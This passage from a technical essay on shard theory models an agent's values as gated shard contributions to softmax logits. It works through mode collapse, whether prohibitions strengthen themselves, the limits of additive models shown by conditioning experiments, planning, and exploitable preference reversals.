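All of the rules above let a reward the agent keeps earning push the logits apart forever, however small the difference between the options. Turner and Michael Einhorn thought this was a flaw. Their example is a language model that completes "We had a" with "wedding", which pays 1, or "party", which pays 0.5. In their simplified algorithm, each update adds the advantage to the logit of the word chosen, and the reference level is the most recent reward:

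| Step | Word | Advantage | Probability of "wedding" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wedding | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0.73 |
| 2 | party | 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 | 0.82 |
| 3 | party | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 | 0.82 |
| 4 | wedding | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.88 |

Each time the model returns to "wedding" after "party", the reward is again higher than expected, and the logit for "wedding" rises by another 0.5. The model ends up almost always giving one answer, which is called mode collapse.

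Turner's fix is to compare the reward with what the agent predicted for the word it chose, instead of with the average reward for the context. After the agent tries each word once, the predictions are exact and the updates stop, with logits of 1 and 0.5 and a probability of 0.62 for "wedding". The policy is then a softmax over the rewards. Turner hoped that a single kind of event would therefore provide only a finite amount of reinforcement. He also thought that less collapse might leave an agent with more shards, and so a greater chance that some of them care about people.

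The limit depends on how quickly the predictions improve. If each prediction moves only a tenth of the way to the observed reward, the updates add up to ten times as much, the logits end at 10 and 5, and "wedding" reaches 0.993. The limit also depends on the scale of the rewards. With rewards of 10 and 100, the logits can differ by 90, which is effectively no limit. An entropy bonus, a common addition that rewards the policy for spreading out its probabilities, also keeps the logits finite. Mei and colleagues prove that with this bonus, the plain gradient converges exponentially fast to a softmax policy. With a bonus weight of 1, that policy is the same softmax over rewards.

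Einhorn tested the proposal on a tiny transformer that played the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, with payoffs that made it best to alternate between cooperating and defecting. PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm, quickly learned to alternate almost every time. With the modified version, the average probability of alternating over ten trials rose above 0.9, then drifted down to about 0.7 after 10,000 rounds of training. The policy didn't collapse, but it also didn't settle where the theory predicted. Results varied between runs and were sensitive to implementation details. Turner and Einhorn suspected that the policy might be drifting toward choosing at random, which would be disappointing. Turner later came to think that reinforcement learning from human feedback contributes less to repetitive language models than he had assumed, though he still considers the theoretical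 analysis correct.

### Do prohibitions strengthen themselves?

In *Positive values seem more robust and lasting than prohibitions*, Turner imagines training an AI in situations where it could kill people and penalising it whenever it does. Even if it acquires a strong shard against killing, he thinks the result is fragile. His comparison is the baby that likes juice. It first learns to drink juice in front of it, then to turn toward juice nearby, then to approach juice from further away. At each stage, the juice shard brings about situations in which it is active again and earns more reinforcement. Refraining from killing someone doesn't lead to more occasions for refraining, so Turner expects the prohibition to remain primitive. (He allows that it might get some reinforcement when a penalty it expected doesn't arrive.)

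Prohibitions learned from penalties and preferences learned from rewards both become harder to strengthen as the better action becomes near-certain. A choice between rewards of −1 and 0 has the same advantage gap as a choice between 0 and 1, so the log-odds of the better action follow the same curve. This is serious for a prohibition, because it has to be very strong. Keeping the chance of any slip over 10,000 decisions below 1% takes log-odds of 13.8. With a step size of 0.1 and a penalty of 1, the plain gradient needs about 5 million updates to get there, and the agent would commit the forbidden act around 74 times along the way.

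The difference appears one step earlier. How good it is to approach juice depends on how reliably the agent then drinks it, which rises toward 1 with training. How bad it is to enter a dangerous situation depends on how often the agent then does the forbidden thing, which falls toward 0. The better the prohibition works, the less reason training gives the agent to stay out of such situations. If trainers give the agent 1,000 updates on each decision, with a step size of 0.1 throughout, the probabilities of the desired choice are:

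| | Juice | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| At the last step | 0.995 (drink) | 0.995 (refrain) |
| One step earlier | 0.995 (approach) | 0.79 (stay away) |

The real difference would probably be larger, because an agent that approaches juice also gets more practice at drinking it, and one that avoids danger gets less practice at refraining. This supports Turner's claim that prohibitions don't chain backwards the way positive values do, at least for an agent that learns only from rewards.

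A comment on *Positive values seem more robust and lasting than prohibitions* suggests that the asymmetry might come from how many outcomes satisfy each kind of value. It compares the juice shard with one that avoids mouldy food, and suggests that few outcomes satisfy a positive value while almost all satisfy a prohibition. If so, the commenter reasoned, a shard against killing might become more sophisticated where it's easy to kill someone by accident, because outcomes without a death are rare there. The same commenter later pointed out that avoiding mouldy food can also take several steps, such as throwing out the old food and buying more.

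The model supports the point about accidents. If entering the dangerous situation leads to an accidental death 5% of the time whatever the agent then chooses, the expected loss from entering no longer vanishes, and the probability of staying away after 1,000 updates is 0.92, compared with 0.79 without accidents. Turner replied that the recurring danger is then a fact about the environment, not something the shard causes. He expected such a shard to become more sophisticated, but felt that some important difference remained that he couldn't quite articulate.

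## Which interactions can the model not express?

In most of the examples so far, each gate depends on one cue, such as whether a doughnut is in view. An agent built this way can learn preferences of any strength, but it cannot learn to act if and only if exactly one of two cues is present.

### One cue but not both

Suppose a light and a tone can each be on or off, and an agent should press a lever when exactly one of them is on. Let x be 1 when the light is on and 0 when it is off, let y do the same for the tone, and let L(x,y) be the log-odds of pressing over waiting. If every gate depends only on the light or only on the tone, then

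L(x,y) = β + u(x) + v(y)

where β comes from the baseline, u(x) is the total contribution of the shards that respond to the light, and v(y) is the total for the tone. Adding up the two situations where the cues match gives the same result as adding up the two where they differ:

L(0,0) + L(1,1) = 2β + u(0) + u(1) + v(0) + v(1) = L(1,0) + L(0,1)

An agent presses more than half the time only if the log-odds of pressing are positive. The task therefore requires the left side to be negative and the right side to be positive, but they are equal. Their difference is the double difference from earlier, which is always zero when each gate depends on one cue. The proof holds for any number of shards, any scores, and both graded and on/off gates.

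Such an agent can get at most three of the four situations right. Choosing randomly doesn't help, because sampling from a softmax over two actions is equivalent to shifting the baseline by a random amount and then taking the action with the higher logit, and the proof applies to every baseline. If the four situations are equally common, the agent is right at most 75% of the time.

A third shard whose gate opens only when both cues are on solves the problem. With a baseline of −2, contributions of 4 from each single-cue shard and −8 from the new one, the log-odds are −2 + 4x + 4y − 8xy:

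| On | Log-odds without the third shard | Probability of pressing | Log-odds with it | Probability of pressing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −2 | 0.12 | −2 | 0.12 |
| Light | 2 | 0.88 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Tone | 2 | 0.88 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Both | 6 | 0.998 | −2 | 0.12 |

A single shard whose gate opens when exactly one cue is on would also be enough. So the general equation can express this behaviour, and only the version with single-cue gates can't.

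*Visual perceptual learning of feature conjunctions leverages non-linear mixed selectivity* describes a task of the same kind, in which people had to look right for a red clockwise pattern or a purple anticlockwise one, and left for the other two combinations. Neither colour nor orientation alone determines the correct direction, so the brain has to respond to the two in combination.

Averaging the shards' probabilities with fixed weights fails for the same reason. The probability of pressing is then the sum of one part that depends on the light and one that depends on the tone, so the same proof applies with probabilities in place of log-odds. A mixture can solve the task if its weights depend on the context. For example, the light could determine whether the agent follows a shard that favors pressing when the tone sounds or one that favors pressing when it doesn't.

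### How many shards does a policy need?

If gates can depend on anything, the remaining limit is the number of shards. After we subtract the baseline, the table of logits, with a row for each context and a column for each action, is the matrix product G·S. With K shards, every row is a weighted sum of the same K rows of scores, so the table's rank (the maximum number of linearly independent rows) is at most K, however complicated the gates are.

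This also gives the number of shards that is always enough. Take the baseline from one context, so that its row becomes zero, and shift each context's logits so that the same action's logit is always zero, which doesn't change the probabilities. With C contexts and N actions, C − 1 rows and N − 1 columns remain, so the agent never needs more shards than the smaller of these two numbers. The doughnut agent has three actions, so two shards with free gates could match anything it did. An agent with two actions needs at most one shard, so the rank limit rules out very little for agents with few actions.

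The limit matters more for a language model, which chooses its next word from a very large vocabulary. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, studied networks whose logits are dot products of d numbers for the context and d numbers for the word, which makes them additive models with d shards and no baseline. They proved that if d is less than the rank of the true table of log probabilities minus one, the network gets at least one context wrong, no matter how good the rest of it is. The "minus one" is there because the softmax subtracts the same number from every entry in a row, which can raise the rank by one, as *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) also shows. (A separate baseline can raise it by one more, so the log probabilities of an additive model with K shards have rank at most K + 2.)

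At the time, d was usually in the hundreds, while the table's rank could have been as high as the vocabulary size, around 100,000. Yang and colleagues suspected that the true rank is high, because it's hard to think of a few hundred basic meanings whose weighted sums could produce all the others. They acknowledged this is hard to prove, since nobody has the true table.

"Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck" replaces the single softmax with a mixture. The network computes several softmaxes and averages their probabilities, with weights that depend on the context. The logarithm of an average isn't a weighted sum, so the rank limit of a single softmax no longer applies. Averaging the logits before a single softmax doesn't lift the limit, because the result is still one weighted sum. On a standard test, the mixture reduced perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model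 is choosing between, from 57.3 to 54.4 with slightly fewer parameters. This improvement is some evidence that a narrow sum loses useful information about language, but it doesn't show how the influences inside a trained agent combine.

Low rank can prevent an action from ever being the most likely. Suppose two shards score four actions (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, −2) and (0, 0), and the baseline is zero. Whatever the gate values, the first three logits sum to zero, so at least one of them is zero or more. The fourth logit is always zero, so the fourth action can tie for first place but can never be the single most likely action. Giving it a baseline of 1 fixes this, because it is then the most likely action when both gates are closed.

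*Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (2022) studies outputs that can never receive the highest probability, whatever the input, and finds that they are rare in practice. It also mentions a speech recogniser whose designers cut its parameters by 30–50% with a low-rank output layer, without any increase in word errors. A low-rank output layer does limit what a network can express, but the network can often work around this.

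### What conjunctive gates cost

We can extend the repair for two cues to any number. With n cues that are each on or off, the log-odds between two actions in every possible situation can take the form

L = β + Σ_i w_i·x_i + Σ_{i<j} w_ij·x_i·x_j + … + w_{12…n}·x_1·x_2·…·x_n

Each product is a conjunctive gate that opens only when all its cues are on. With n cues there are 2ⁿ terms and 2ⁿ situations, so exactly one set of weights fits any given behaviour. For two cues, the weight on the pair is the double difference, which is the logit with both cues on, minus the logits with each cue on alone, plus the logit with neither on. For the lever, this is −2 − 2 − 2 − 2 = −8. Statisticians call the model with all 2ⁿ terms a saturated log-linear model. Functional analysis of variance gives the same kind of decomposition for cues that take many values.

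A model with every conjunction fits anything and so predicts nothing. With ten cues, the number of situations left over to test the model depends on how many cues a gate can combine:

| Each gate depends on | Terms to fit | Situations left as tests |
|---|---|---|
| One cue | 11 | 1,013 |
| Up to two cues | 56 | 968 |
| Up to three cues | 176 | 848 |
| Any number of cues | 1,024 | 0 |

Each extra term leaves one fewer situation that could refute the model. With ten cues, allowing all pairs adds 45 terms, which is a modest loss. An agent that responds to thousands of features would have millions of pairs, and someone would have to specify in advance which of them matter.

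Yang and colleagues describe the same trade-off in language modelling. The older n-gram models stored a separate probability for each word after each preceding string of words. With enough parameters they can represent any language, but they overfit, because the probabilities learned for one string are little help in predicting what follows another.

Conjunctions are also slow to learn. If ten independent cues are each on half the time, all ten are on together in one situation in 1,024. A shard's scores don't change while its gate is closed, so a shard gated on all ten would rarely get training. An agent that learns by reinforcement should therefore tend to have simple gates, unless particular combinations come up often.

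The number of terms can be a misleading measure of complexity. If the agent should press when an odd number of the ten cues is on, the expansion needs all 1,024 terms, but a single gate for "an odd number of cues" is enough. A researcher makes a bold prediction by proposing that gate before seeing the behaviour, since picking any gate that fits afterwards only lists what the agent did.

### Switching off, lifting a ban and getting used to doughnuts

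The lever task is artificial, but several ordinary ways for influences to affect each other also give a nonzero double difference.

Suppose a fire alarm makes an agent lose interest in doughnuts without making it averse to eating. A doughnut normally adds 2 to the log-odds of eating over waiting, but adds nothing during an alarm. A separate alarm shard that contributes −2 gives the correct log-odds when a doughnut is present, but it also lowers them when there is no doughnut and the alarm should make no difference. Changing the doughnut shard's gate to "doughnut and no alarm" solves this.

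If the alarm also switches off nine other appetites, this repair has to change ten gates. It would be simpler to make each gate depend on the alarm shard's activity, h(c), which lies between 0 and 1. The effective gate of each appetite is then g_i(c)·(1 − h(c)). The two versions produce the same behaviour until something changes the alarm shard. If training weakens that shard's response to a faulty alarm, all ten appetites return under the shared version. With ten separate conjunctions, training would have to adjust each gate separately for the faulty alarm.

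Permission is a less obvious case. Suppose an agent may take medicine freely from an open shelf but needs permission to take it from a locked cabinet. The log-odds of taking it should be −10 at the cabinet without permission and 0 otherwise. A lock shard that contributes −10 and a permission shard that contributes +10 give the right log-odds at the cabinet. But permission also adds 10 at the open shelf, so the agent takes the medicine there with probability 0.99995 instead of 0.5. The same happens at the cabinet if two people give permission and each adds 10.

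One conjunctive gate is enough in this case. The lock shard's gate should open only when the cabinet is locked and nobody has given permission, and permission should add nothing to the logits itself. If the ban is a hard veto, the gate has to work this way, because no finite contribution from permission could offset −∞.

The second doughnut that Baker worries about in *A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling* doesn't require a new shard either. If the first doughnut adds 2 to the logit for eating and the second adds only 0.5 more, the double difference is −1.5, but a single shard can produce this with a gate of 1 for one doughnut and 1.25 for two. The modeller can make predictions by committing to a rule for how the gate depends on the number of doughnuts. For example, if each doughnut adds a quarter as much as the one before, the gate for three is 1.3125.

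*Summation in autoshaping* (Rescorla and Coldwell, 1995) reports some evidence on combinations like this. Sixteen pigeons learned that two coloured shapes on a screen meant grain was coming and that two others didn't. By the end of training, they pecked about 146 and 114 times a minute at the two rewarded shapes. When both appeared together, they pecked no faster than at one alone. A second experiment with shapes that drew less pecking had the same result, so the birds probably weren't just pecking as fast as they could.

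However, the birds may have had trouble recognising the shapes side by side. Rescorla and Coldwell found that influences added up when at least one of the two stimuli was diffuse, or when the shapes came one after the other. They noted that where other researchers had found such summation, it was "rarely linear in form". Nonlinearity alone doesn't count against the additive model, because pecks per minute aren't log-odds, but finding no increase at all is harder to explain.

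### Ranking, competition and bargains

A shard has strict priority if other shards decide only where it has no preference. Suppose a fire shard rules out staying in the building, and other shards choose between two exits. The additive model comes close to this if the fire shard puts staying 20 logits below either exit and the other shards can narrow that gap by at most 10. A hard veto on staying makes the priority exact. In both cases the other shards choose the exit, so no conjunctive gate is needed.

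Ranking several influences complicates the gates. Suppose a lockdown shard has a hard veto on both exits. During a fire in a lockdown, the fire and lockdown shards together rule out every action, and the softmax is undefined. If fire ranks higher, the lockdown gate must stay closed during a fire. With ten ranked shards, the lowest shard's gate must open only when its own cue is on and the other nine cues are off. This rule is simple, but it expands into 512 products of cues.

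Closing a gate also does more than give the higher shard priority, because it removes the lower shard's influence even on choices where the higher shard does not favor any option. If the lockdown shard also favored the guarded exit over the unguarded one, the agent would ignore that preference during a fire. To keep it, the model has to change so that the agent chooses in stages. The agent first discards the actions the top shard opposes, then applies the next shard to the remaining actions, skipping any veto that would leave no actions.

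In winner-take-all competition, only the most active shard affects the choice. This requires gates that depend on each other. Say the doughnut shard scores eating 2 and has a gate of 0.6, the thinness shard scores it −3, and waiting scores 0 with both. As the agent approaches a mirror, the thinness gate rises from 0.59 to 0.61:

| Rule | Log-odds of eating before | After | Probability of eating before | After |
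|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both contributions added | −0.57 | −0.63 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Only the most active shard | 1.2 | −1.83 | 0.77 | 0.14 |

If cues are only on or off, a conjunctive gate can record which shard wins when both are on. Graded gates have to compare activity levels, so the logit becomes

z(a,c) = b(a) + Σ_i h_i(g_1(c), …, g_K(c))·s_i(a)

where h_i equals g_i for the most active shard and 0 for the rest. One could call h_i the gate and keep the original equation, since it is still a function of the context. But then nobody could describe one shard's gate without knowing about the others. With a thinness gate of 0.5, for example, the thinness shard contributes nothing while the doughnut shard is there and −1.5 if someone removes the doughnut shard. Millidge's guess that circuits compete through a normalising step would have this consequence if the step applied to the circuits'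 activity instead of to the actions.

Bargaining is the most ambitious interaction that shard theorists have proposed. Udell and Noosphere89 write in an overview of shard theory that some shards may be sophisticated enough to be modelled as negotiating with each other, which could help explain why people act against their better judgement. One sceptic doubts that shards in the brain engage in sophisticated game theory.

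Some apparent bargains need no negotiation. Suppose one shard cares mostly about dinner and another mostly about which film to see, and the agent picks both at once:

| | Thai, comedy | Thai, thriller | Pizza, comedy | Pizza, thriller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner shard | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Film shard | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Sum | 4 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Probability | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

Each shard gets its way on what it cares about most and gives way on the other choice, although neither responds to the other.

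A real bargain also depends on what each side would get without a deal. John Nash's standard solution picks the option with the largest product of the two sides' gains over that fallback. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the additive model can express this rule if each shard scores an option by the logarithm of its gain. An option that leaves a shard no better off than its fallback then scores −∞, so every shard has a veto.

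This works only while the fallbacks stay the same. Suppose a shard values three options at 10, 6 and 3, and scores each by the log of its gain over the fallback. With a fallback of 0, the scores are 2.30, 1.79 and 1.10, with gaps of 0.51 and 0.69 between neighbouring options. If the fallback rises to 2, the gains are 8, 4 and 1, and the gaps become 0.69 and 1.39. The first gap grows by a factor of 1.36 and the second doubles. A gate multiplies all of a shard's gaps by the same number, so it can't produce this change. The scores would have to depend on the context. A second shard could make up the difference for these three options, but then neither shard alone would represent a party to the bargain.

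Trading concessions over time, such as pizza tonight for Thai food tomorrow, requires memory as well. A gate that opens when a deal is in force could make the agent keep to the deal. But the model doesn't explain how the shards would reach it, because they would have to anticipate each other's behaviour over several steps.

### Animals that learn more than sums

Psychologists ran into the same limit in experiments on conditioning. The Rescorla–Wagner model, which explains blocking, assumes that the strength of two cues together is the sum of their separate strengths. *Accounting for individual differences in human associative learning* notes that people and animals can solve problems that would be impossible under this assumption. The best-known is negative patterning, in which each of two cues alone leads to an outcome but the two together don't. Negative patterning has the same structure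 as the lever task.

Durrieu, Wystrach and colleagues (2020), in *Fruit flies can learn non-elemental olfactory discriminations*, gave flies electric shocks with each of two odours but not with their mixture. The flies then chose between the mixture and one of the single odours in a T-shaped maze. A second group received the shocks and the odours at separate times, so the researchers could subtract the flies' natural dislike of the mixture. After one round of training, the flies avoided the mixture more than the single odours, as expected if the two odours' effects add. After five rounds, they preferred the mixture.

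Given a choice between the mixture and an odour they had never met, the flies still avoided the mixture, though less after five rounds than after one, so they hadn't simply learned to treat it as a new smell. Durrieu and colleagues think this fits unique-cue theory, in which an animal responds to each odour and also to something specific to the combination. In the additive model, the response to the combination is a third shard with a conjunctive gate, which takes longer to learn than the single-odour shards.

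Bees can also solve negative patterning. In *Visual learning performance in free-flying honey bees*, Kuklovsky, Avarguès-Weber and colleagues (2026) trained 30 bees on it and on simple colour discrimination. Bees that did better on the simple task also tended to do better on negative patterning (rank correlation 0.61). The correlation doesn't show that the two tasks use the same mechanism, since a bee that sees colours well would have an advantage in both.

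Another kind of learning, called occasion setting, resembles one shard opening another's gate, because one cue signals whether a different cue currently means anything. Holland (1986), in *Temporal determinants of occasion setting in feature-positive discriminations*, studied it in rats that received food after a light and a sound, but not after the sound alone. Rats rear up or go to the food cup for a light that signals food, and jerk their heads for a sound that does, so their movements showed which cue was driving the behaviour.

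The rats' response depended on the timing. When the light and the sound began together, the rats reared and went to the food cup, as if the light alone signalled food, and seldom jerked their heads. When the light began ten seconds before the sound, they jerked their heads during the sound, but almost never when the sound came without the light. In that case, the light apparently controlled whether the rats responded to the sound, instead of producing its own response.

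An additive model could still reproduce this second result, because acting only when two cues are both present doesn't require a conjunctive gate. With a baseline of −6 for head-jerking and contributions of 4 from the light and 4 from the sound, the log-odds are −2 with either cue alone and 2 with both. *Loss of Hierarchical Control by Occasion Setters* makes the related point that an animal's success on such a task doesn't reveal what associations it has learned.

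Pairing the light with a different sound tests whether the light adds a fixed amount to head-jerking. If it does, it should help with any sound that is about as weakly associated with food. In Holland's experiments, the light had no effect on a sound that had once signalled food but no longer did, or on one that the rats had heard with food only a few times. It did help with a sound that had needed a different light in training. This transfer also counts against a conjunctive gate that requires one particular light and one particular sound, because such a gate would not transfer at all. According to *Ambiguity drives higher-order Pavlovian learning*, this kind of transfer is usually strong but incomplete. A gate shared by all the sounds that have needed a light would fit better than either simpler model.

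How well a gating cue transfers to a new stimulus may also depend on the reward. Bonardi, Bartle and Jennings (2012), in *US specificity of occasion setting*, trained rats with one light that signaled when a sound would be followed by sucrose and another that signaled when a different sound would be followed by oil. When a light came before a sound it hadn't been paired with, the rats responded more if both had been trained with the same food. Ordinary summation couldn't explain the result, because pairs of simple cues didn't show this advantage in their experiments.

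A more recent experiment used a task that single-cue shards can't solve. Peterson, Maheras and colleagues (2024), in *Sex differences in discrimination behavior and orbitofrontal engagement during context-gated reward prediction*, rewarded 62 rats for one sound only when the room was lit and for another only when it was dark. Each sound and each lighting condition came with reward equally often, so neither sound nor lighting alone predicted reward. After 72 sessions, 40 of the rats had learned to spend at least 50% more time at the food port on rewarded trials than on unrewarded ones, for both sounds. Those 40 took 47.8 sessions on average, and the other 22 did not reach this criterion.

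Another group had the same task, except that the two rewarded combinations led to different foods. These rats needed only 17.3 sessions. Peterson and colleagues suggest that sums can help here because the light and the first sound both point to one food, and the dark and the second sound both point to the other.

The additive model reproduces this if seeking each food counts as a separate action. Suppose each lighting condition and each sound adds 3 to the logit for seeking its own food, and waiting has a logit of 5. On a rewarded trial, one food has a logit of 6 and the other 0, so the rat seeks food with probability 0.73. On an unrewarded trial, both foods have a logit of 3, and the probability is 0.21. This is consistent with the proof about the lever, because going to the food port here combines two actions.

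## What happens when the agent plans instead of reacting?

The additive model has so far scored single actions, such as eating or pressing a lever. In Chan's account of shard theory, shards bid to a planner, the part of the agent that assembles sequences of steps, rather than voting directly on actions. In his example, a juice shard does no planning itself but brings a memory of drinking juice to a baby's attention, because doing so previously led to plans that included juice.

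We can keep the equation and let *a* stand for a whole plan instead of a single action. A shard's score for a plan is then the sum of its scores for the steps. This version predicts different behaviour from the single-action version.

### Single steps and whole plans

Suppose an agent stands at a junction, and its shards score going left and going right equally. Each corridor ends in a room with only one available action, worth 5 logits in the left room and 0 in the right. An agent that applies the softmax at each step picks each corridor with probability 0.5, because the 5 logits enter the softmax only in the left room, where there is no other action to choose. An agent that applies the softmax to whole plans compares totals of 5 and 0, so it goes left with probability e⁵/(e⁵ + 1), or about 0.993.

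Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an expert's goals from the expert's behaviour, already uses a softmax over plans. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the standard formula, in which a plan's probability is proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of its features. This distribution contains as much of each feature as the expert's behaviour does and is otherwise as random as possible. If the features are shard scores and the weights are gates, this is the additive model for plans, except that the weights never change.

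A step-by-step agent can imitate the planner if each move's logit includes the value of what follows, which is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the possible continuations' scores. At the junction, that adds 5 to left and 0 to right. The agent can compute these numbers by working backwards from the end of each corridor, which requires a world model that predicts where its actions lead. It can also get them from training, if past rewards have taught its shards to favour the left corridor. An agent that got them from training behaves like the planner until someone swaps the contents of the rooms. The planner then changes corridor as soon as it knows about the swap, while the trained agent keeps going left until further training changes its scores.

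The readings also differ in how they treat branching. Suppose every plan scores 0, but the left room offers one thing to do and the right room three. If the agent chooses step by step, it goes left half the time and does each of the three things on the right with probability 0.17. If it chooses among whole plans, each of the four has probability 0.25, so it goes right three times out of four. *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL* (2020) considers the unequal treatment of equally good plans a flaw of the step-by-step version, called label bias. But the plan version has the red bus/blue bus problem, in which adding near-identical options to a group makes the agent choose that group more often. If the right room in the first example offered 148 pointless variations worth 0 each, the agent would choose each corridor about equally often, although no shard favours any of the variations.

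Chance causes another difficulty, because the plain formula holds only where the current state and action fully determine the next state, according to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026). Suppose a gamble pays 5 logits one time in ten and otherwise 0, and the alternative is a certain 2. If the agent exponentiates each payoff and then averages by probability, the gamble gets 0.1 × e⁵ + 0.9 = 15.7 against e² = 7.4. The agent then gambles with probability 0.68, as if it could choose the outcome. A sensible planner has to score the gamble by its expected value of 0.5 instead, which lowers the probability to 0.18.

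### When each shard looks ahead by itself

Shards could also each work out how good a first move is for their own purposes, and the agent could then add up these values. Leon Lang's account, in which each shard runs in full and the last layer adds the results, would work this way if the shards looked ahead. The sum can be badly wrong, because each shard assumes that it will control the later steps:

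| Plan | Doughnut shard | Friend shard | Total | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then the doughnut | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0.11 |
| Left, then the friend | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0.11 |
| Right, to a café with both | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0.79 |

An agent that samples whole plans from a softmax goes right 79% of the time. If the shards instead value the first move separately, each gives left a value of about 4.02, because its favoured outcome can be reached from there. The values sum to 8.04 for left and 6 for right, so the agent goes left 88% of the time and reaches a fork where it can satisfy only one shard.

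*Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that this error always has the same sign. When the overall goal is a weighted average of several goals, the true value of a move is never higher than the weighted average of its separate values. The same holds for plain sums if the agent's moves fully determine what happens. According to *Composable Energy Policies for Reactive Motion Generation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021), there is no error when only one step remains, but over longer horizons the agent has to work backwards using the combined goal. *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2018) proves that the size of the error depends on how much the separate policies diverge. In the example, if the doughnut and the friend were in the same room on the left, the shards would favor the same moves there and the sum would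 be almost exactly right.

### Bids for attention

Most agents can't sum over all plans. With three actions per step, there are 59,049 ten-step plans, so a planner can consider only a few of them. Chan's juice shard affects which plans the baby considers by making it think of juice, rather than by adding points to a plan.

The additive model can represent a shard that brings juice to mind if recalling juice is an action with a logit, and Chan allows actions internal to the agent. Suppose juice comes to mind one time in ten, and the planner picks the juice plan 20% of the time once it considers it, so the baby goes for juice 2% of the time. A shard that adds 2 to the logit for recalling juice raises this to 9%. Even a very strong shard of this kind can't raise it above 20%, because the planner still has to choose the juice plan over the others. A shard that adds to the plan's score can raise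 the 20% itself, but it has no effect when the plan doesn't come to mind.

### One utility function per context

While the context stays the same, the gates stay the same too, and the contributions add up to one number per action or plan. These numbers form a utility function, a single scale on which the agent ranks its options. The softmax maximises this utility noisily, since of all ways to randomise, it gives the highest expected utility plus entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are. If eating is 2 logits ahead of waiting, and waiting is 1 ahead of leaving, then eating is 3 ahead of leaving, so the agent can't prefer eating to waiting, waiting to leaving, and leaving to eating. An observer who watched the agent choose in only one context couldn't tell whether it had ten shards or one goal.

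A planning agent with shards differs from an agent with one goal only if its gates change with context. An agent with one goal can also behave differently in different places, as people do when they carry umbrellas only in the rain, but it always ranks the same outcomes the same way. We could still write one utility function for the doughnut agent by treating "a doughnut eaten in front of a mirror" and "a doughnut eaten elsewhere" as separate outcomes, but if we can split outcomes by context without limit, we can fit any behaviour this way, just as we could with the all-purpose shard.

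A change of context reverses a preference between two options when it changes the sign of their log-odds. If the gates are non-negative, this can't happen when the baseline and every shard favour the same option. With a zero baseline and two opposed shards, the ranking depends on the ratio of the gates. Before gating, the doughnut shard puts eating 2 logits ahead of waiting and the thinness shard puts it 3 behind, so the agent is more likely to eat than wait whenever the doughnut gate is more than 1.5 times the thinness gate.

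### Can someone exploit the reversals?

Suppose the agent holds a voucher for a salad, and its shards rate a doughnut voucher against a salad voucher just as they rate eating against waiting. A trader offers to swap vouchers for a coin, and paying a coin costs the agent 0.5 logits. In a room with a doughnut, the agent accepts the doughnut voucher with probability 0.82, since the log-odds are 2 − 0.5. The trader then leads it to a room with a mirror, where it pays another coin to swap back with probability 0.92. In 76% of such rounds, the agent ends up where it started, two coins poorer. If it stayed in the first room, this would happen in only 6% of rounds. (It would still happen sometimes, because a noisy maximiser occasionally makes a bad trade.)

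The exploit works only if the trader can control or at least predict the agent's context, the vouchers last from one room to the next, the price is small compared with the logit gaps, and the agent ignores the pattern of trades. If the agent's context includes a memory of earlier trades, a shard that opposes losing money could learn to block the second swap. An agent that buys a doughnut and eats it hasn't been exploited, because it got something it ranked above the coin when it paid.

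Thane Ruthenis thinks agents with such goals would be "dutch-booked all the time", meaning led through trades that leave them worse off whatever happens. He argues this in *Value Formation*, a post on how an agent's reflexes could turn into goals. The trader example supports him for agents that react to each room as it comes. The argument doesn't establish how often a real agent would meet someone or something that acts like the trader, and the pressure on the agent depends on this. A shard theorist who replied to the post denied that the theorems about coherent preferences require a single goal. On this view, utility is more like a measure of trade-offs in a given context than a target the agent pursues everywhere.

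### Steering towards and away from other shards

Some actions change the context and so determine which gates open next. For example, a health shard might steer a person away from a candy store, so that the candy shard never becomes active. The claim that strategic shards could take over an agent depends on this effect. Chan calls such shards agentic because they pursue a goal in all contexts.

Say the health shard is always active and scores buying candy −3. The candy shard scores it 5, but its gate opens only at the store. The agent is choosing between a short way home past the store and a long way that costs 1 logit of effort:

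| Plan | Logit when the agent sets out | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Short way, buy nothing | 0 | 0.71 |
| Short way, buy candy | −3 | 0.04 |
| Long way | −1 | 0.26 |

If the gates didn't change, the agent would carry out its plans with these probabilities, because a softmax over plans is consistent with a softmax over the remaining steps. But the candy gate opens at the store, which raises the logit for buying to 5 − 3 = 2, so the agent buys candy there with probability 0.88. As a result, it buys candy on 65% of walks, although it planned to on only 4%.

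Suppose the agent can predict that its candy gate will open. It expects the short way to lead to candy 88% of the time, so it scores the short way −2.64 and takes the long way with probability 0.84. It buys candy on only 14% of walks. The health shard is no stronger than before, and the candy shard still usually outweighs it at the store. But the agent chooses its route at the start of the walk, where the candy shard is inactive, so the health shard usually steers it the long way.

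Given the scores and gates, the additive model captures both contests. The prediction that links them needs a world model that covers the agent's own future behaviour. Reinforcement could also teach the health shard to oppose taking the store's street without any prediction. This habit would fail if the store moved to the other street, whereas an agent that predicts its own behaviour would switch streets once it learned of the move. Chan's distinction between agentic shards and reflexes depends mostly on this difference and on how many contexts a shard is active in.

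Chan adds that avoiding the store also deprives the candy shard of reinforcement, so it gradually loses influence. But under the update rule, a shard's scores don't change while its gate is closed, so the candy shard only stops growing. It would shrink only with something like regularisation, which pulls all parameters towards zero in many training setups. If each update shrank the candy shard's score by 0.1% and nothing restored it, the score would fall from 5 to 1.84 after 1,000 updates. With the health shard still at −3, the agent would then buy candy at the store with probability 0.24 instead of 0.88.

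Chan expected agents to become more agentic overall as they become more coherent, but was unsure how this would happen. He thought shards might merge or reconcile instead of taking control from each other.

### Alice, Rick and value drift

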